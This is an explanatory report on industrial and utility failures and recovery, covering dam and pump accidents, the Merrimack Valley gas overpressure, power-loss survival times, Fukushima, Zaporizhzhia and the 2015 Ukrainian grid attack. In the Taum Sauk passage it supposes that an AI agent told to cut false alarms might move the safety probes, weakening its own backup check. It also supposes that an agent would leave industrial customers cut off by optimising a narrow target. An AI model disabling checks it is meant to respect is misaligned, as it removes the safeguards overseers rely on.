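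An article in Water Power Magazine gave a different explanation about a year after the accident. It estimated that, during operation, the water pushed down on the turbine with a force of about 7,500 tonnes, on top of the machine's own weight of 1,500 tonnes. That should have held the cover in place even without bolts. The article suggests that the gates admitting water to the turbine closed too quickly after the unit lost its load. The water below the turbine would have kept moving away, leaving a cavity, and then slammed back up into the machine. Someone might have shortened the closing time so that the plant could follow demand faster, in which case the main cause would be how the unit was controlled.

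The author calls this speculative, and Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009) reports that the regulator had already rejected a hydraulic shock. Still, the force estimate shows a gap in the official account, which also does not explain why two other units failed so violently.

Poor maintenance seems the larger cause. Fatigue cracks take time to grow, and an undamaged turbine would probably have survived a few hours of rough running. But the plant did not have to use Unit 2 so hard. If all nine available turbines had the same limits as Unit 2, running four in the upper range and five in the lower could have produced any total from 2,280 to 3,885 MW, and running six in the upper range and three in the lower could have produced 3,420 to 4,635 MW. These arrangements cover every total the plant produced that night, and switching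 between them would have moved only two turbines through the rough range. Seven of the other turbines could also have met the peak while Unit 2 stood idle.

The real schedule would have been harder, because the limits vary between machines and with the water level. Even so, the automatic system seems to have followed demand without an effective rule to keep Unit 2 out of its rough range. The unit's vibration monitor was also out of service, according to an engineer's presentation that Water Power Magazine cites.

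### Limits that a command cannot change

In April 2025 an intruder gained control of a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and left it open for hours. Taum Sauk failed while its staff were doing their normal work, but the water released at Bremanger did no damage because the river could carry the flow. The sizes of the valve and the riverbed limited the harm, and neither could be changed remotely.

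Taum Sauk had no such physical limit. Its pumps kept running because of a false water-level reading. The only backup was a set of probes, which staff could move and reprogram whenever false alarms became a nuisance. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway large enough to handle the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. False readings can cause the same kind of harm in gas pressure control, as in the Merrimack Valley in 2018.

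An AI agent running the pumps might have done better than the operator if it had compared the sensors with the tunnel gauge or with the time the pumps took to raise the water, since both showed that something was wrong. But an agent told to reduce false alarms could also have raised the probes, since that reduces them. The backup therefore has to be independent of the agent, like the separately wired check that the breaker in British Columbia lacked.

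## The Merrimack Valley gas overpressure of 2018

On 13 September 2018, gas at several times its normal pressure entered homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and killed one person. The pressure regulators were working, but they were responding to a false low reading, as the pump controls at Taum Sauk had. Most customers did not have gas again until December.

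### How a low-pressure network holds its pressure

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied the area through cast-iron mains dating from the early 1900s. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gas arrived at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi), and 14 regulator stations reduced it to a little under half a psi (12 inches of water column). The mains carried gas at the pressure that stoves and boilers use, so houses had no regulators of their own.

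A regulator is a valve that adjusts to the pressure in the main it feeds, to which it is connected by a narrow pipe called a sensing line. When customers use more gas, the pressure drops and the valve opens wider. As the pressure recovers, the valve closes a little. Each station had two regulators in a row, each with its own sensing line. The "worker" normally controlled the pressure, and the "monitor" was meant to take over if the worker let too much gas through.

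In a high-pressure network, the mains carry more pressure than appliances can take, so every house has a regulator with built-in overpressure protection. This makes a fault in the main unlikely to reach many homes. The Merrimack Valley system had no such protection between the regulator stations and the appliances.

### An old main that still steered the regulators

Columbia was replacing a cast-iron main under South Union Street in Lawrence with a plastic one. Crews laid the plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the network, so both mains carried gas at the same pressure. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station, about half a mile from the final work site, remained attached to the old main. This did no harm while the two mains were connected.

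Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, the crew isolated the old main by closing the valves on the bypass pipe that connected it to the plastic main and then cutting the pipe. Pressure in the old main fell as the remaining gas leaked away or burned. Both regulators at Winthrop Avenue detected the fall and opened. This raised the pressure in the plastic main but not in the old one, so the reading kept falling and the regulators opened fully.

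Within minutes the crew saw their gauge rise above the expected reading, and a fitting blew off the plastic main into a worker's hand. They plugged the leak but could already hear sirens and see smoke in several directions.

The extra pressure turned small flames in the houses into large ones that set fire to whatever was near them. These fires caused most of the damage, while gas explosions destroyed several homes. High pressure can also blow out a pilot light and let unburnt gas collect in a building, as it did in some homes in Centralia, Missouri, in 1982. The person who died in Lawrence, an 18-year-old man, was sitting in a vehicle when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, including three firefighters, and seven other firefighters had minor injuries.

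### Alarms without a valve to close

Columbia's parent company, NiSource, monitored the network from a control room in Columbus, Ohio.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | Sensors recorded a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 | The first high-pressure alarm sounded, at 15 inches of water |
| 4:06 | The controller called the on-call technician in Massachusetts |
| 4:08 | A sensor in Andover showed the highest pressure the system allowed |
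| 4:11 | Lawrence's fire department received notice of the emergency |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off |
| 5:19 | A gauge at a house near the work site still read 2.5 psi, nearly six times normal |
| 7:24 | Crews had closed the valves at all the stations |
| 6:27 a.m. | Columbia confirmed that the whole low-pressure network was shut down |

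The controller responded to the alarms within two minutes, but the control system could only display pressures, not operate the valves. Federal rules did not require remote valve control. Technicians had to drive to the 14 stations to find the one feeding in high-pressure gas. That took 26 minutes from the first alarm.

Remote valves would have shortened the emergency, but probably not prevented it. Seven minutes passed between the rise in pressure and the first alarm, and the fire department heard of the fires seven minutes after that. A controller would also have had to work out which station was at fault or close them all, which would have cut off thousands of homes. Restoring gas service is slow even when nothing has broken. Anyone who gives an AI agent control of such valves would have to accept some mistaken closures in exchange for a faster response.

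The network's operators also took hours to give state officials and fire commanders maps of the low-pressure mains. Without the maps, officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave and had the electricity cut off to remove sources of ignition, both over a larger area than necessary.

### Why the second regulator did not help

If the worker regulator had jammed open, the monitor regulator would have limited the pressure. But both sensing lines ended in the same main, so isolating that main left both regulators unable to sense the pressure in the mains they supplied. The NTSB calls this a common mode failure. The reversed wires in British Columbia had defeated three devices in the same way.

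The station met federal rules, which required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", could disable both regulators. Both examples involve physical damage, and Columbia had likewise treated excavation as the only danger to sensing lines. In 2015 NiSource had warned its staff that cutting off a sensing line could lead to "a catastrophic event". The warning's precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

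The accident had a close precedent in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that contained its regulators' sensing lines, and the regulators overpressurised more than 750 service lines. The NTSB had investigated six other cases of high-pressure gas entering low-pressure networks since 1969. One of them, in Chicago in 1992, killed four people.

Some of Columbia's staff knew that crews had to move the sensing lines first. In October 2016 a construction leader emailed the department that maintains the regulators to say that crews would eventually move the lines, but nobody turned the email into a work order. The department did not take part in the project's safety reviews, where its signature was optional, and the employee who received the email later left the company. The field engineer planned the job mainly from the company's digital map, which did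 not show sensing lines. An AI agent planning from the same map would have had no more reason to include them.

NiSource partly blamed the city of Lawrence, because a suspension of work during street paving had delayed the project by more than a year, during which nearly all its staff changed. The NTSB rejected this and concluded that the same plan would have caused the same accident two years earlier. That may be too certain, since the people who knew about the lines might have remembered them in time, but a step this important should not have depended on anyone's memory.

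The NTSB suggested several safeguards for such work, including relief valves that vent excess gas, slam-shut valves that close when the pressure is too high, and staff posted at the stations. A slam-shut valve would need to measure pressure in the live main, or it would fail as the pressure regulators did. The agency also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that no single error or equipment failure could defeat. After the accident, NiSource began installing automatic pressure controls on all its low-pressure networks.

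### Why gas comes back slowly

Electricity returned to the Merrimack Valley within three days, once crews had made sure that restoring it would not ignite leaking gas. Gas takes longer to restore because many older appliances keep a small pilot light burning, and if the supply stops and then returns, gas can flow past the unlit pilot into the room. Newer appliances usually shut off the gas when there is no flame, but the gas company rarely knows which homes have them.

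Restoring a network therefore involves work at every address:

1. Crews visit each building and close the valve at the meter, with a locksmith if nobody is home.
2. They test the mains for leaks and repair any they find.
3. They purge the mains, pushing out any air with fresh gas, because a mixture of roughly 5 to 15% gas in air can burn.
4. They bring the mains up to normal pressure while the meters are still closed.
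5. They return to each building, check its pipes for leaks, open the meter, and light and test every appliance.

Columbia cut off gas to 10,894 customers, 8,447 in the immediate area and 2,447 outside it who lost service as a precaution. Other gas companies sent 586 technicians and 57 supervisors. By the morning of 16 September, two and a half days after the fires, crews had turned off all 8,600 affected meters, which was only the first step of the recovery, according to WBUR's *Merrimack Valley Residents Displaced After Gas Explosions Are Allowed To Return Home* (2018).

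### Newport, Rhode Island: a week without repairs

Four months later, a gas network about 80 miles to the south lost pressure. On 21 January 2019, one of the coldest days in more than a decade, customers were drawing unusually large amounts of gas from the pipeline that supplies Newport. Before dawn, a backup power supply failed at a Providence plant that turned liquefied gas back into vapour, so the Providence area also drew more from the pipeline.

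The pipeline's operators then tried to send more gas through a station at Weymouth, Massachusetts. A programming error there made the controller greatly overestimate the flow, and its valves repeatedly opened and closed. The flow fell by nearly three-quarters instead of rising by about a quarter. The valves were again responding to a false reading, but this one was too high, so they held gas back.

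The Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers' *Summary Investigation Into the Aquidneck Island Gas Service Interruption* (2019) concluded that the outage would not have happened without all three causes. That finding rests on a simulation by Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, which had an interest in spreading the blame. The state did not check the simulation independently. It also faulted the local gas company, a National Grid subsidiary, for keeping no equipment on the island to vaporise liquefied gas.

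By 4 p.m. the supply pressure was recovering, which made the situation more dangerous because gas was about to flow back into homes where pilot lights had gone out. Customers had reported about a thousand failures, scattered across Newport. The company had 449 emergency valves in the city but no workable plan for isolating parts of the network. At 6:50 p.m. it decided to shut down the whole low-pressure system. The outage affected 7,455 customers, many of whom still had gas when the company made that decision.

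Associated Press (2019) reported that crews began to repressurise the mains on Friday, four days after the shutdown, and by Sunday morning had restored gas to more than 5,100 of about 6,400 affected customers in Newport itself. National Grid assigned a thousand employees to the response (National Grid, 2019). Although the failure was reversible, the outage lasted seven days, more than ten times as long as the Iberian blackout.

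### Merrimack Valley: three months of replacement

Crews in the Merrimack Valley could not simply relight the pilots, because the appliances could no longer be assumed safe after the high pressure. Columbia also replaced the old network. *Independent Assessment of Columbia Gas of Massachusetts’ Merrimack Valley Restoration Program* lists about 46 miles of new mains and service lines, the pipes that run from the main to each building. Crews also tested nearly 12 miles of existing main and approved it for continued use.

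Columbia had planned to replace 58 miles of pipe in all of Massachusetts in 2018. After the accident, it laid most of that length in three communities in under three months. Some of this work improved the system, since the new network runs at high pressure and has a regulator at each house. Reusing the old mains might have been quicker, but it would have left the same weakness in place.

Columbia also replaced nearly 18,500 boilers, water heaters and stoves by August 2019, according to the Associated Press. About 7,000 customers received new heating equipment in 2018. About 900 others had their old equipment repaired to get them through the winter and replaced the following summer, the Associated Press reported. Meanwhile, about 2,300 families lived in hotels, apartments and trailers.

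By early December, 98% of customers had gas again, according to WHDH, a Boston television station. Fewer than 200 were still waiting, because they had chosen to arrange the work themselves. ENR's *Gas Service Nearly Fully Restored About 14 Weeks After Mass. Pipeline Explosions* reports that more than 8,000 customers were affected. Columbia therefore reconnected about 100 customers a day on average, compared with more than 1,000 a day in Newport.

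### Estimating the time to relight

Most of the difference comes from how long a crew spends at each house. A simple estimate is

time = customers ÷ (crews × closings a day) + work on the mains + customers ÷ (crews × relightings a day).

Suppose a town has 7,500 customers. Each crew can close 20 meters a day or relight 10 homes, and testing and refilling the mains takes two and a half days. With 250 crews, closing the meters takes a day and a half and relighting takes three days, for a total of seven days. These figures are assumptions chosen to resemble Newport, so the match does not confirm the formula. They still show how the total changes with the number of crews, or when each home needs two days of appliance work instead of a short visit.

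| Crews | Relighting only | Two crew-days of work in each home |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 days | 310 days |
| 100 | 14 days | 156 days |
| 250 | 7 days | 64 days |
| 500 | 5 days | 33 days |

Doubling the crews from 250 to 500 saves about two days when homes only need relighting, because the work on the mains takes just as long, but it saves a month when appliances need replacing. Borrowed crews therefore help most after a failure that damages appliances, provided there are enough boilers for them to install.

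Missed visits also add time. If a fifth of customers are out when a crew arrives, relighting takes at least 20% more visits, and the last few homes can take much longer. The estimate also assumes that crews can finish any new mains while others work in the houses. If they can't, crews must finish the mains before relighting the homes, however many crews are available.

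## How long plants and networks survive without power

Some equipment breaks because the power goes off. Metal solidifies in smelters, water freezes in unheated pipes, and nuclear fuel overheats when its cooling pumps stop. Each of these systems has a store that runs down during an outage, such as the heat in a furnace, the water in a tank or the diesel on site. The time until damage begins is roughly

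time = store ÷ (rate of loss − any supply that continues).

How long a plant or network survives without power depends partly on physical limits, such as how much heat a furnace can hold. Owners can extend that time by storing more fuel, draining pipes or installing emergency pumps. Survival times range from less than a second to weeks, so the order in which operators reconnect customers can determine how much damage a blackout does.

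### Aluminium smelters

An aluminium smelter makes its metal in hundreds of steel tanks called pots, which form a potline in which the same direct current passes through one pot after another. In each pot, the current separates aluminium from oxygen in a bath of molten salt and keeps the bath at about 960 degrees Celsius. That is only about ten degrees above the temperature at which the bath starts to solidify, so it begins to freeze within minutes of a power cut.

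Heat stored in the bath and the metal keeps the aluminium in a smelting pot molten for a few hours after the power fails. Suppose a pot holds 8 tonnes of bath and 15 tonnes of aluminium, and loses heat at a steady 0.5 MW. Freezing the bath releases about 500 kilojoules per kilogram, or 4,000 megajoules in total, which offsets the loss for 2.2 hours. The aluminium then releases another 4,950 megajoules as it cools by 300°C to its freezing point of 660°C, which takes 2.8 hours. The metal therefore begins to solidify after about five hours. A real pot loses heat more slowly as it cools and its crust thickens, so it may last somewhat longer.

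Solid bath barely conducts electricity, so turning the current back on does not restart a frozen pot. Crews have to dig out or melt the solid material one pot at a time, and the lining may have cracked as it cooled.

Early on 1 December 2016, a transmission fault in Victoria, Australia, cut power to the Portland smelter for about five and a half hours, according to Mining Weekly's *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa's Portland smelter*. Metal solidified in more than 200 pots, according to AlCircle's *Alcoa starts 2017 with uncertainty over Portland smelter and Suralco shut down*. The operator, Alcoa, shut down one of the two potlines. Judd (2016), in *Alcoa Portland to run at one-third capacity*, reported that about 23% of the other was out of circuit. Three weeks later the smelter was still running below 30% of capacity, according to Engineering News' *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter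 running at 30% capacity*.

Alcoa began restarting the smelter in January, after a deal with the state and federal governments. Engineering News' *Portland back to full capacity* reported the end of the restart in October 2017, ten months after the fault. Some of the delay was financial, since the smelter's future had been in doubt before the outage and Alcoa was negotiating over whether to keep it open.

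The Portland smelter lost far more production during its recovery than during the outage itself. Before the fault, it was running at nearly 85% of its rated capacity of 385,000 tonnes a year, so five and a half hours of lost output would have been about 200 tonnes. If output then climbed evenly from 30% to 85% of capacity over ten months, the smelter lost roughly 88,000 tonnes during the recovery, more than 400 times as much.

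The Iberian blackout of April 2025 affected Alcoa's San Ciprián smelter in north-western Spain differently because most of it was already idle. Alcoa had stopped production at the 228,000-tonne plant in December 2021 and begun a phased restart in early 2024 (Argus Media, 2025). Only 6% of the pots had power when the blackout struck, according to Metals Wire's *Alcoa and Ignis EQT restart San Cibrao aluminium relight after Spain-wide blackout*.

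The owners suspended the restart until the Spanish government had explained the blackout and how it would prevent another. SMM's *Alcoa Restarts San Ciprián Smelter Following Government Assurances* (2025) reports that they resumed in July, eleven weeks later, after receiving assurances about the grid. Reuters' *Alcoa sees up to $110m loss as Spain aluminium smelter restart delayed* (2025) gives a new completion date of mid-2026. The delay seems to have come mainly from the fear of a second blackout. If every pot had been hot, a 16-hour wait for power, the longest in Spain, would almost certainly have frozen them all.

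The heat stored in an aluminium smelter's pots limits how long it can go without power, and extra insulation extends that time only slightly. Smelters prepare mostly by arranging to get power back sooner, through a second transmission line, a nearby power station or priority in reconnection. They can usually go without power for an hour or so, and some grid operators pay them to disconnect in emergencies, which is safe only if the operators reconnect them in time.

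### Glass furnaces

A glass furnace holds molten glass at around 1,500 degrees and normally runs continuously for ten years or more. Many furnaces burn natural gas, but they still need electricity for the fans that feed air to the flames and the pumps that circulate cooling water. A power cut can therefore put out the flames even when gas is available, and the loss of cooling water can overheat metal parts set into the furnace wall.

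When a glass furnace loses power, the glass gradually thickens until it stops flowing, and the furnace's brick lining can crack as it cools and shrinks. A large furnace holds enough heat to give staff hours to respond. If they have backup generators, they can keep the glass molten with a reduced flame. Otherwise they may have to drain it so that they don't have to break out a solid block later, but the lining may still need rebuilding, which takes months.

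### Chip factories

Chip factories print circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, in cleanrooms with tightly controlled air and temperature. NXP, a chip maker with two factories in Austin, Texas, says that losing power, gas or water for even a fraction of a second pauses the factory's systems and forces a full recheck of equipment and wafers. Backup generators take seconds to start, so they cannot prevent this pause without batteries or other stored energy to cover the gap.

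On 15 February 2021, the day the Texas grid came close to a total blackout, NXP learned that it would lose electricity so that homes could have it. Its gas and water supplies then fell sharply. Backup generators kept the stored chemicals and gases safe, and about 20 people stayed at each factory day and night, but production stopped. NXP had only hours to shut down, which takes about a week when planned, followed by two weeks to restart.

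The utilities came back in late February. Staff then had to make the buildings safe, check the air and test nearly 1,000 pieces of equipment in each factory, many of them for particles a thousandth the width of a human hair. The safety checks were still incomplete in mid-March.

The cold also burst copper pipes in the air-handling units. The cleanrooms normally stay within one degree of their target temperature, but without heating they became far colder. NXP had expected the air-handling units to last as long as the buildings, so nobody had designed a way to remove them. Crews cut out the damaged units, removed part of the roof and used a crane to lift each 1,000-pound unit through the opening, with less than 12 inches to spare. The crane then lowered in new coils.

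Samsung's factory in Austin also stopped. ChannelNews' *Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*

 reports that the shutdown lasted four weeks, affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won. In dollars that is $270 million to $360 million, according to DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m, Pyeongtaek fab expansion coming soon*, or roughly $3,800 to $5,100 for each affected wafer. A Samsung executive told investors that advance notice of the cuts had given staff time to prepare, and that the factory had recovered sooner than expected.

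Advance notice of a power cut reduces wafer losses because staff can finish some steps and store the remaining wafers. It protects the pipes only if staff also drain them or keep the building warm. Most of the wafer losses therefore come from a physical limit, but better preparation could have prevented much of the damage to the buildings.

### Water networks

Water pumps need electricity, but most networks also store water in towers or hilltop tanks, from which it flows by gravity. Suppose a town has a full tank of 12,000 cubic metres and normally uses 500 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tank would last 24 hours with no pumping. If backup generators ran enough pumps to supply 300 cubic metres an hour, it would last 60 hours.

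| | Normal use | Use doubled by burst pipes |
|---|---|---|
| No pumping | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Backup pumps running | 60 hours | 17 hours |

In a mild season, backup pumps give the town two and a half days of water. In a severe frost they give it less than a day, because leaks use up most of the water they add. People often leave taps dripping to keep their pipes from freezing, which is sensible for each household but drains the tank faster.

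Low pressure can also contaminate the water. Mains always leak a little, but nothing gets in as long as the pressure inside is higher than outside. When the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep in, or water from customers' plumbing can flow back into the main. The utility then has to restore the pressure, flush the mains and test for bacteria. The test alone takes about a day, so advice to boil water usually outlasts the outage.

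Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. The growing ice often splits a pipe indirectly, by trapping liquid water between itself and a closed tap and raising the pressure there. Draining the pipe prevents this.

The 2021 storm left half the residents of Texas without clean running water, according to NXP's account. The cold burst pipes and cut power to pumps at the same time, so networks lost supply as their leaks grew. This was a common-cause loss, like the freezing of the state's power stations and the units meant to restart them. How long a water network can run without power depends on its tank size and backup pumps, both of which depend on preparation.

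### District heating

In much of eastern Europe, a central plant heats water and pumps it through mains to radiators in hundreds of buildings. If the hot water stops flowing, each building cools towards the temperature outside, approximately according to

inside = outside + (starting temperature − outside) × e^(−hours ÷ τ),

where τ is a number of hours that depends on the building's mass and insulation. If τ is 50 hours and the rooms start at 20 degrees, they reach freezing after about 80 hours when it is −5 outside, 36 hours at −19 and 25 hours at −31. Doubling τ with better insulation doubles all three times.

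Pipes in cellars, stairwells and outside walls freeze sooner than the rooms. In the Zhigansky district of Yakutia, in Russia's Far East, a fire shut down the heating plant on New Year's Eve 2024, and residents had no heating for six days at −50 °C. Pipes and radiators burst in homes that were still above freezing, some at 5 to 7 °C, according to The Moscow Times' *Heating Failures Hit Russia's Far East Amid Subzero Temperatures* (2025). Residents probably kept the rooms from getting much colder by using space heaters, which quickly sold out in shops.

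On 22 January 2006, two heating mains burst in Alchevsk, a town of 130,000 in eastern Ukraine, as temperatures fell to −31 degrees. The rest of the system beyond the breaks froze, according to Kyiv Post's *Accident in Alchevsk may boost communal reform*. Hundreds of buildings lost heat, including schools and hospitals, and one resident reported two degrees in her flat. *Alchevsk disaster, 2006* (Lavreniuk, Shvets and Yaroshenko, 2006) puts the number of people without heat or water at more than 60,000. The sewers also froze.

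By 1 February, ten days after the break, crews had restored heat to only about a third of the residents, and the authorities were starting to evacuate children, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine To Evacuate Children From Freezing City* (2006). President Viktor Yushchenko had promised to restore heat to the city within 12 days. The emergency ministry blamed the failure on long neglect of pipes more than 25 years old, while Yushchenko blamed the local authorities. Both could be right, because old pipes explain why the mains burst, but draining the buildings in time could have prevented much of the damage that followed.

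Stakhanov, a town of 100,000 a few kilometres away with equally worn pipes, was better prepared because it had already put separate boilers in nearly all its schools. The boilers would not have kept homes warm, but the town would still have had some heated buildings after a similar failure.

Kyiv faced long cuts to power and heating in January 2026, during the war with Russia. Photographs published by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) show residents gathered in heated tents in their courtyards on 15 January, when it was −19 degrees in the city centre. 112.ua's *The Alchevsk scenario of 2006 does not pose a threat to Kyiv* reports the view of Andriy Zakrevskyi, of a Ukrainian energy association, that a freeze like Alchevsk's could reach at most 10% of Kyiv's housing, though he doubted even that. The figure is one expert's judgement, not a measurement.

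If the heat returns for several hours a day, frost damage is much less likely than in a single cut of the same total length, because the building warms up again and the water keeps moving. Alchevsk, now under Russian occupation, was again without proper heating that winter, according to Kyiv Post's *Russians Freeze From Negligence While Kyiv Freezes From War*.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

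A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. A textbook approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

share = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2),

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table applies it to a reactor that produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, roughly what a 1,000 MW power station needs. The last column assumes that the water starts at 20 degrees.

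| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water it would boil away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 44 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW | 20 tonnes an hour |
| 3 years | 0.01% | 0.3 MW | 0.4 tonnes an hour |

More detailed calculations give a higher figure for the first hour, around 1.5%. If nobody replaces the water that boils away, the fuel is eventually uncovered. It then overheats and melts, and its metal casing reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode.

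A nuclear plant's cooling pumps normally draw power from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators start automatically. Engineers call the loss of both a station blackout. Batteries can then run the instruments and valves for some hours, and in many reactors the decay heat makes steam that can drive a pump. Nobody can switch off the decay heat, and the time before it damages the fuel depends on equipment and water that the owner has to provide.

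### Fukushima, March 2011

Three of the six reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant were running when an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the backup diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical switchboards, along with the batteries of Units 1 and 2.

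The three reactors then lasted for very different times, as later reconstructions by the plant's owner, TEPCO, found.

| Reactor | Cooling that remained | Fuel damage began |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Almost none, because valves on its emergency condenser had closed | About 4 hours after the earthquake |
| Unit 3 | Steam-driven pumps, controlled with surviving batteries | About 42 hours |
| Unit 2 | A steam-driven pump that kept running without control power | About 77 hours |

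Hydrogen explosions at Fukushima Daiichi wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4 and hampered the crews who were trying to pump in water. Units 5 and 6, which had been shut down before the earthquake, survived because staff powered both reactors with the one air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 that escaped the flood. Crews took nine days to bring outside power to the first of the damaged units. The government and TEPCO expected dismantling the plant to take 30 to 40 years.

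The plant had several diesel generators for each reactor, but most were where the same wave could reach them. Adding more in the same basements would have made little difference. Two reactors survived because one generator was of a different type and in a different place.

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, U.S. rules required each reactor to withstand a station blackout for a limited period, typically four or eight hours. In March 2012, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every plant to prepare for a blackout of indefinite length. Operators must first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment brought from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots to supply this off-site equipment, and the commission made the requirements permanent in 2019. Japan's 2013 standards also require backup power and cooling that an earthquake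 or tsunami would not disable at the same time.

### Zaporizhzhia: a month on diesels

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and lies on the front line of the war. Russian forces have occupied it since March 2022, and it has produced no electricity since September of that year. It had ten power lines before the war. By summer 2025 one was left, and on 23 September that line failed too.

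Diesel generators ran the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant for 30 days, the longest loss of outside power any nuclear plant had experienced, according to the plant's statement in Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*. United24 Media's *IAEA Urges Swift Power Restoration* reports that on 30 September eight generators were running, nine were on standby and three were under maintenance. The plant had about 20 days' fuel at the start, according to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*, so it must have received more diesel or cut its consumption to last 30 days. Its spokeswoman said that staff had planned fuel supplies in advance.

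The repair was relatively simple. Technicians replaced broken cables, some insulators and a support arm on one tower. Most of the recovery time went to gaining access to the line, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear safety body, first had to negotiate a local ceasefire, and specialists had to clear mines.

The long shutdown made the situation less dangerous than Fukushima's. Suppose a reactor's cooling system holds 300 tonnes of water and loses no heat to its surroundings. Three years after shutdown, decay heat would warm the water by about 0.8 degrees an hour, so staff would have days before it boiled. One day after shutdown, the water would warm by 40 degrees an hour. If every generator stopped, the fuel could still melt unless power returned in time, according to UN News (2025). The plant also had mobile generators for such an emergency.

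Staff later used this slack to save diesel. The plant lost outside power again on 20 August 2026, and restoring it took 18 days, including three days of repairs under another ceasefire. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the plant had faced a possible station blackout as its fuel ran down. Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026) reports that on 8 November the plant lost outside power for the 27th time in the war and the 16th that year.

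The Zaporizhzhia plant lost external power for the 28th time on 25 November. Four of its 19 diesel generators started, and staff later stopped two of them. To save diesel, they also turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the cooling pumps for two spent fuel pools running. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the reactor coolant was warming but still within its normal limits, so staff would need to restart pumps from time to time. The diesel would last more than ten days if the plant kept operating this way. With the heating off, however, a hard frost could damage pipes on the site.

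Russia proposed a ceasefire for repairs from 5 December, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Crews had repaired a backup transformer near the plant during an earlier ceasefire, but fighting had since destroyed it.

### Whom to reconnect first

When supply is short, operators have to decide which customers to cut off. A plan that treats every megawatt alike would not distinguish a smelter in its fourth hour without power, which is close to ruin, from one that has just lost power. Rotating the cuts helps customers that can rebuild their reserves between cuts, such as buildings that can warm up again, but not a chip factory, which would have to recheck its equipment after each one.

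An AI agent could track many more of these limits than a person can, and move the power cuts so that fewer customers reach them. But it would need current information about each site, including how long the power had been off, how much diesel was left and whether staff had drained the pipes. An agent that minimised only the number of customers without power would tend to leave large industrial users disconnected, and a smelter could lose most of a year's output as a result, even if nothing on the grid was damaged.

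| System | Time until damage | What breaks | Recovery time | What preparation can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | About 5 hours | Pots freeze | 10 months at Portland | Only how soon power returns |
| Glass furnace | Hours | Glass sets and the lining cracks | Months if the lining needs rebuilding | Backup burners, fans and cooling, or draining |
| Chip factory | Less than a second for wafers, longer for pipes in a frost | Wafers, then pipes and air handlers | About a month at Samsung's Austin factory | Advance notice, generators, drained pipes |
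| Water network | Half a day to a few days | Pressure and water quality, then pipes in a frost | A day or more for testing, longer for burst pipes | Tank size, backup pumps, drained pipes |
| District heating | About a day at −31 degrees, longer in milder weather | Pipes and radiators | More than 10 days in Alchevsk | Draining, separate boilers, insulation |
| Reactor just shut down | 4 to 77 hours at Fukushima | Fuel melts | Decades | Batteries, diesels and portable pumps in separate places |
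| Reactor shut down for years | Days once all power has gone | Fuel could melt | No fuel damage at Zaporizhzhia in 30 days on diesels | Diesel deliveries and access to the power lines |

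## Running by hand after control systems fail: Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. The control systems took months to recover.

### The attack and the evening after it

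The companies were Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, which carry power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. At about 3:30 p.m. intruders began opening breakers through the companies' own control screens. Staff, locked out of their workstations, could only watch the cursors move. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. CISA attributes the attacks to Russian state hackers.

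Reports differ on how many substations were affected. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives at least 27 and describes that figure as probably low. The true number must be higher, since Kyivoblenergo alone reported losing 30. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on a U.S. government team's interviews in Ukraine, puts the total at over 50.

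The intruders also hindered recovery by wiping computers, changing passwords and corrupting the small devices that relay commands from the control room to the substations. Neither the companies nor the manufacturer could repair these devices, so the companies had to replace them. One company lost its internal phone links to regional offices and substations, and a flood of fake calls blocked a customer call centre.

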